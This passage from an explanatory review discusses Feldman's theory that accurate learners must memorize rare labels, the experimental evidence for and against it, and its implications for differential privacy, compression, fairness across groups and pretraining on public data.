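The studies above remove examples, while *Random Label Prediction Heads* keeps them and tries to stop the network from memorizing them. The method assigns each image a random label and penalizes the network when a small extra output layer can predict that label from the network's features. This pushes the network toward features that do not identify individual images.

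The most relevant test used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images. With memorization suppressed, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images, while accuracy on larger classes sometimes rose. This fits the theory's claim that memorization matters most for rare inputs, but the test is imprecise because Feldman's argument is about subpopulations seen once or a few times, and a class of 79 images may contain both common and rare subpopulations. The penalty used to suppress memorization was also ten times as strong as the one that worked best on the full ImageNet, so it may have damaged more than memorization.

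On the full ImageNet, suppression raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, and lowered training accuracy. The generalization gap shrank, so the average memorization score must have fallen too. This is consistent with Feldman's claim that a learner close to the best achievable accuracy has to memorize. A network well short of that accuracy can still gain from memorizing less, as ordinary regularization helps on ImageNet.

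On CIFAR-100, the suppression penalty lowered test accuracy but left training accuracy unchanged. The generalization gap therefore grew, and so did the average memorization score. Because the penalty did not reduce label memorization in Feldman's sense, the drop in test accuracy is little evidence for the theory's claim that limiting such memorization hurts accuracy.

### Combining rare features

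In Feldman's model, memorizing an example helps only on that example's own subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, argue that the benefit can be larger when a model can combine what it has memorized. They proved that, for a linear model, fitting the training data recovers many features seen only once. The model can then predict accurately on new combinations of these features.

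They also tested the idea on small neural networks. Each input consisted of three images, and the task was to predict the sum of their labels. Most images were ordinary digits, but ten were unfamiliar characters that each appeared once in training. Each test input contained two of these characters, a combination absent from the training data.

Networks that processed each image separately had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18 when trained without regularization. With strong weight decay, their test losses rose to between 0.64 and 2.87, although their training losses stayed at about 0.05 or below. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer failed in both cases, with losses of about 23.

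So memorizing a rare example can help with inputs that don't resemble it as a whole, if the architecture lets the network reuse the relevant part. But the test reused the exact character images from training, so it did not measure whether the networks could recognize new drawings of the same characters. Strong weight decay may also have harmed the networks in other ways.

### Evidence against the theory

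In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit and colleagues argued that memorization is not necessary for learning. They found that some regularization techniques make a network much worse at fitting random labels without noticeably lowering its accuracy on real data.

Feldman replies that nearly all of these networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly, while their test accuracy was at most 78%. This implies a generalization gap of about 22 points or more, and an average memorization score of at least about 0.22. The networks were less able to fit a completely random dataset, but they still memorized many real labels. Only two of the techniques kept training accuracy noticeably below 100%, at around 97%. With those two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also had lower test accuracy. The experiments therefore do not contradict the theory,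 which does not require a network to be able to fit random labels.

A more serious limit is that memorization can hurt when the data contain spurious correlations, as Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues showed in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (ICLR 2025). Suppose most training pictures of cows show grass and most pictures of camels show sand. A network can label nearly all of them by the background and memorize the few exceptions. Its training error is then zero, so training no longer pushes it to learn what a cow looks like, and it fails when cows on sand become common.

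This does not refute Feldman's theorem, because the theorem measures error on the distribution that produced the training data, and the harm in the example appears mainly when the distribution changes. But the example does show that the benefit of memorization depends heavily on coupling. If the network fits a cow on a beach using some accidental detail of that one photograph, it gets the training label right but still mislabels the next cow on a beach. Coupling is then weak, and memorizing the label brings almost none of the benefit the theory predicts.

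## What the theory implies for privacy, regularization and small groups

If accurate learners have to memorize rare labels, then limiting memorization should make them less accurate. Feldman works out how much accuracy is lost by memorization-limited algorithms, whose memorization score never exceeds a fixed bound γ for any example in any dataset.

If m labels are equally likely and the other examples carry no information about a singleton's label, such an algorithm gets the label wrong with probability at least 1 − 1/m − γ. With ten classes and γ = 0.5, that probability is at least 40%. With ten classes, the bound is no longer informative once γ reaches 0.9, because random guessing is already right 10% of the time.

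If the other examples carry information about the label, 1/m is replaced by p, the probability of the most likely label given those examples. When p is 0.8, the bound implies no loss for any γ above 0.2. A cap on memorization therefore increases loss only for labels that are both rare and hard to predict.

### Regularization and compression as caps

Feldman applies this result to regularization and model compression only informally. A complexity penalty discourages exceptions for single labels, which is a plausible reason to expect a cap, but this reasoning does not determine γ for a given amount of weight decay or pruning.

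At its usual strength, regularization seems to limit memorization only weakly. The ImageNet network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained with dropout and weight decay fitted 91% of random labels, which implies an average memorization score of about 0.91. Since the limit γ has to hold for every dataset, it is at least 0.91 for this algorithm. The minimum error rate that the theory guarantees on unpredictable singletons is then at most 9%, so the theory is compatible with the finding that the same regularization improves accuracy on real labels.

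Compressing a network does not necessarily put a tight limit on how much it can memorize either. The 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 contain about 166,000 bits of information in total, while a network pruned to a million 32-bit weights can hold 32 million bits. Whether training can use that capacity to fit rare labels is an empirical question.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does come with a provable cap. It limits how much any single training example can affect the output of an algorithm, so that someone who sees the trained model learns little about whether a particular person's data was in the training set. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set E of possible outputs,

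Pr[output in E, training on S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[output in E, training on S′] + δ.

Smaller values of ε mean stronger privacy. At ε = 1, changing one example can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 2.7, and at ε = 8 by at most 2,981. The parameter δ allows a small additional difference, and researchers usually set it far below 1/n. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues recommend testing at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8, which covers the range researchers usually consider (*Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, 2026).

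Feldman's Theorem 4.8 requires only a much weaker guarantee than ordinary differential privacy. This guarantee protects the labels but not the images, and only against someone who sees a single prediction of the model. Every differentially private algorithm meets it, so the theorem applies to all of them.

To derive the cap, suppose a singleton's label y is drawn at random from m equally likely labels. A model trained with another random label in place of y has no information about y, so it predicts y with probability 1/m. Privacy then implies that the model trained on the original dataset predicts y with probability at most e^ε/m + δ.

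With ten classes and a negligible δ, an ε of ln 6 ≈ 1.79 limits this probability to 60%. Setting γ = 0.5 gives the same limit and therefore the same guaranteed loss. Once e^ε reaches 10, at ε ≈ 2.3, the limit is 100% and the bound no longer guarantees any loss.

A slightly longer argument, which is not in Feldman's paper, gives a tighter cap. Suppose a private algorithm would predict "ship" with probability a if the singleton's label were "ship". If the label is "bird" instead, the algorithm must still predict "ship" with probability at least a/e^ε, ignoring δ. The same holds for every other wrong label, and the m prediction probabilities must sum to 1. Averaged over the possible labels, the probability of fitting the right one is therefore at most e^ε/(e^ε + m − 1).

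| Greatest chance of fitting an unpredictable label | ε = 1 | ε = ln 6 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten classes, Feldman's cap | 27% | 60% | no limit | no limit |
| Ten classes, tighter cap | 23% | 40% | 69% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 classes, Feldman's cap | 0.27% | 0.60% | 2.0% | no limit |
| 1,000 classes, tighter cap | 0.27% | 0.60% | 2.0% | 75% |

Assylbekov and Takhanov note that the cap on memorization does not depend on the faulty step in Feldman's central theorem. When labels are independent and equally likely, the averaging argument for memorization-limited learners gives a lower bound on the excess error the cap causes. In the Zipf setting with 50,000 points, 50,000 examples and ten classes, privacy at ε = 1 then lowers accuracy by at least 5.9 percentage points.

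Feldman's limit on accuracy weakens quickly when a subpopulation has more examples, because changing ℓ labels multiplies the effective ε by ℓ. At ε = 1 with ten classes, the limit rises from 27% for a subpopulation seen once to 74% for one seen twice, and it disappears for one seen three times. The unavoidable loss of accuracy from privacy therefore falls mainly on subpopulations with very few examples.

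### Why the cost differs between groups

A population may consist of several groups, each with its own common and rare subpopulations. Feldman calculates how much limiting memorization increases error in three cases, all with ten equally likely classes, a Zipf prior and γ = 0.5. The corrected theorem gives the same figures because the labels are independent.

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Best achievable error | Added error from the cap |
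| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If a dataset of 60,000 examples contains 50,000 from one group and 10,000 from another, and each group has 5,000 subpopulations, the same cap lowers accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group. If each group has 50,000 examples but one has 25,000 subpopulations and the other has 5,000, the more varied group loses about twice as much accuracy. In both cases, the disadvantaged group has a larger share of its members in subpopulations with only one example in the dataset.

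The cap raises the smaller group's error by more percentage points, from 11.3% to 14.8%, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% for the larger group. In relative terms, though, the larger group's error almost doubles, while the smaller group's rises by about a third. The increase in percentage points also levels off as a group shrinks further. With 1,000 examples instead of 10,000, it would be about 4.3 points, because most of the group's error would then come from subpopulations absent from the training data.

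Feldman suggests balancing the losses in accuracy across groups by regularizing or compressing less for the groups that lose most. One could also give these groups a larger ε, but their members would then have weaker privacy protection.

### Measured effects of private training

The standard method for training neural networks privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each step it computes a separate gradient for every example in a batch, clips any gradient longer than a fixed limit by scaling it down to that limit, and adds random noise to the sum. Clipping limits how much any one example can change the sum, and the noise hides the change that remains.

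Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested how differential privacy affects accuracy on a small class in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). They cut the number of 8s in MNIST from 5,851 to 500, trained networks on the reduced data, and compared accuracy on the 8s with accuracy on the 2s, none of which were removed.

| Training | Accuracy on "8" | Accuracy on "2" |
| --- | --- | --- |
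| Not private | 97% | 99% |
| Private, ε = 6.23 | 77% | 98% |

Clipping alone lowered accuracy on the 8s to 93%, and so did noise alone. Combining them caused the large drop. A batch of 256 contained only two or three 8s, and their gradients were much longer than those of other digits, so clipping removed most of their effect. The noise then drowned out what was left. Training for longer did not close the gap.

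Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same tendency in other tasks. Private training lowered accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in Standard American English. In a dataset of animal photographs, small classes generally lost the most accuracy, but reptiles did well despite being fairly rare, so the loss depends on a class's difficulty as well as its size.

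These results go in the direction Feldman predicted, but his bound does not explain their size. With ten classes and ε = 6.23, Feldman's cap places no limit on the chance of fitting a singleton's label, and the tighter cap still allows a 98% chance. The digit 8 also had 500 examples, and Feldman and Zhang found that networks memorize very little of MNIST. Most of the 20-point drop must therefore come from the way DP-SGD works, and a better private algorithm might avoid it.

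In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyzed this mechanism mathematically for a two-layer network. In their model, each input has a part shared by its whole class and a part that varies from input to input. To classify atypical inputs well, the network has to memorize patterns in the variable part. Clipping shrinks the updates that build this memory, and the added noise disrupts it. They proved that a privately trained network has a much higher error on atypical inputs than overall, and experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

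Their result concerns one algorithm on simplified data, whereas Feldman's covers every private algorithm but implies little when ε is large. They also define atypical inputs as those whose variable part strongly activates a network trained without privacy. This selects inputs on which that network has an advantage, so the gap might be smaller if atypical inputs were defined only by their rarity.

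### Measured effects of compression

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, compared many pruned networks with many unpruned ones. They flagged an image whenever the most common prediction differed between the two sets. This method does not require true labels, so a developer can use it to look for possible harm in unlabeled data.

A follow-up study, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020), found that compression left the overall error largely unchanged, but that a disproportionate share of the errors occurred on a small part of the data. It used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, to show how this can become a fairness problem. According to Feldman, both studies found the largest increases in error on atypical examples, as the theory predicts.

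But the harm depends on how developers compress the network. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that, with suitable pruning and additional training, networks can lose up to 90% of their weights without becoming more biased, though bias appeared at higher levels of pruning. One would expect this if moderately pruned networks still have enough capacity to memorize rare labels.

### Accuracy with and without public data

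Private training from scratch remains far less accurate than ordinary training. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) still cites results from 2022 as the best for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 from scratch: 56.4% accuracy at ε = 1 and 81.4% at ε = 8. Mokhtari and colleagues credit better results to a later method that also uses no public photographs but first trains the network on synthetic images generated by random processes.

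The method in *End-to-End Differential Privacy* protects images but not their labels, and it reaches 82.96% accuracy at ε = 1. Because the method can memorize labels, Feldman's theorem does not limit it. The improvement over 56.4% is therefore compatible with the idea that protecting labels lowers accuracy, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to isolate that effect.

Pretraining on public data makes a much larger difference. Developers first train a network on images that need no protection, then use DP-SGD only to adapt it to the private data. Mokhtari and colleagues report 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 for a network pretrained on ImageNet. On ImageNet itself, Google DeepMind (2022) reported 86.7% at ε = 8 after pretraining on another dataset, close to the best non-private accuracy at the time. Without public data, accuracy in the same research was only 32.4%.

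Feldman's argument that privacy unavoidably reduces accuracy assumes that the learner cannot predict a rare label without seeing it. Pretraining can make this assumption false, so these results are consistent with his bound. A network that has already learned from public photographs to recognize many kinds of bird may classify an unusual bird correctly without memorizing anything from the private data. In the bound, p is then close to 1 and the predicted loss of accuracy is close to zero. The network may still have memorized rare examples from the public dataset, which the privacy guarantee does not cover.

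This works only if the public data resembles the private data. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore tested two medical datasets, CheXpert (chest X-rays) and EyePACS (retinal photographs). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The rows below are for the same kind of network, trained in full.

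| Dataset | Pretraining | AUC, ε = 1 | AUC, ε = 8 | AUC, not private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CheXpert | none | 76.9% | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| CheXpert | ImageNet | 78.5% | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| EyePACS | none | 55.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| EyePACS | ImageNet | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

Pretraining raised the private AUC in every case, but it did not always narrow the gap between private and non-private training. On EyePACS, it widened the gap from about 7 points to 14 at ε = 1 and narrowed it from about 4 points to 3 at ε = 8. Larger pretraining datasets help further. The best private AUC that Mokhtari and colleagues list for CheXpert is 89.2% at ε = 8, against 93.7% for the best non-private model.

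*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) also reports mixed results. On UKA-CXR, a chest X-ray dataset, pretraining on ImageNet reduced the gap at ε ≤ 9 from 24 points to 9. It also reduced the gap on one of the four other chest X-ray datasets but widened it on the other three, partly because networks trained from scratch on them had less performance to lose. Pretraining on everyday photographs evidently does not make all medical labels easy to predict, so the premise of Feldman's bound may still hold for specialized data.

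### Memorizing labels and storing whole examples

A model can memorize labels without storing or revealing whole training examples, but Brown and colleagues constructed problems where it must store them, because it needs the contents of a rare example to recognize others like it. In one of these problems, each input is a string of d bits from one of many clusters. Members of a cluster share the same values at a small, randomly chosen set of positions, and their other bits are random. A learner that has seen only one member cannot tell which bits are shared, so it has to retain a large share of that member's bits to recognize the next one. Brown and colleagues proved that an accurate model for these problems must contain a constant fraction of all the information in its training data, even though most of that information is irrelevant to the task.

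This is a worse problem for privacy than label memorization, because the model has to retain the peculiar details of unique examples. But the theorem concerns the amount of information in the model and does not show that an attacker could extract it efficiently. Simple attacks did recover examples from logistic regression models and neural networks trained on synthetic data of this kind. The proof also assumes that the clusters are independent, which Brown and colleagues consider a significant simplification for language and images.

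Feldman et al. showed that a learner needs to memorize less when it has several examples of a cluster. In the bit-string problem, a position where two members of a cluster differ cannot be one of the cluster's fixed bits, so each additional example reveals more of the irrelevant bits. With k examples, the required memorization is proportional to d/4ᵏ, up to logarithmic factors. If each cluster is instead a Gaussian cloud around a random center, every coordinate carries a little useful information, and the required memorization falls only as d/k. Going from one example to five therefore reduces the required memorization by a factor of about 256 in the bit-string problem but only about 5 in the Gaussian one.
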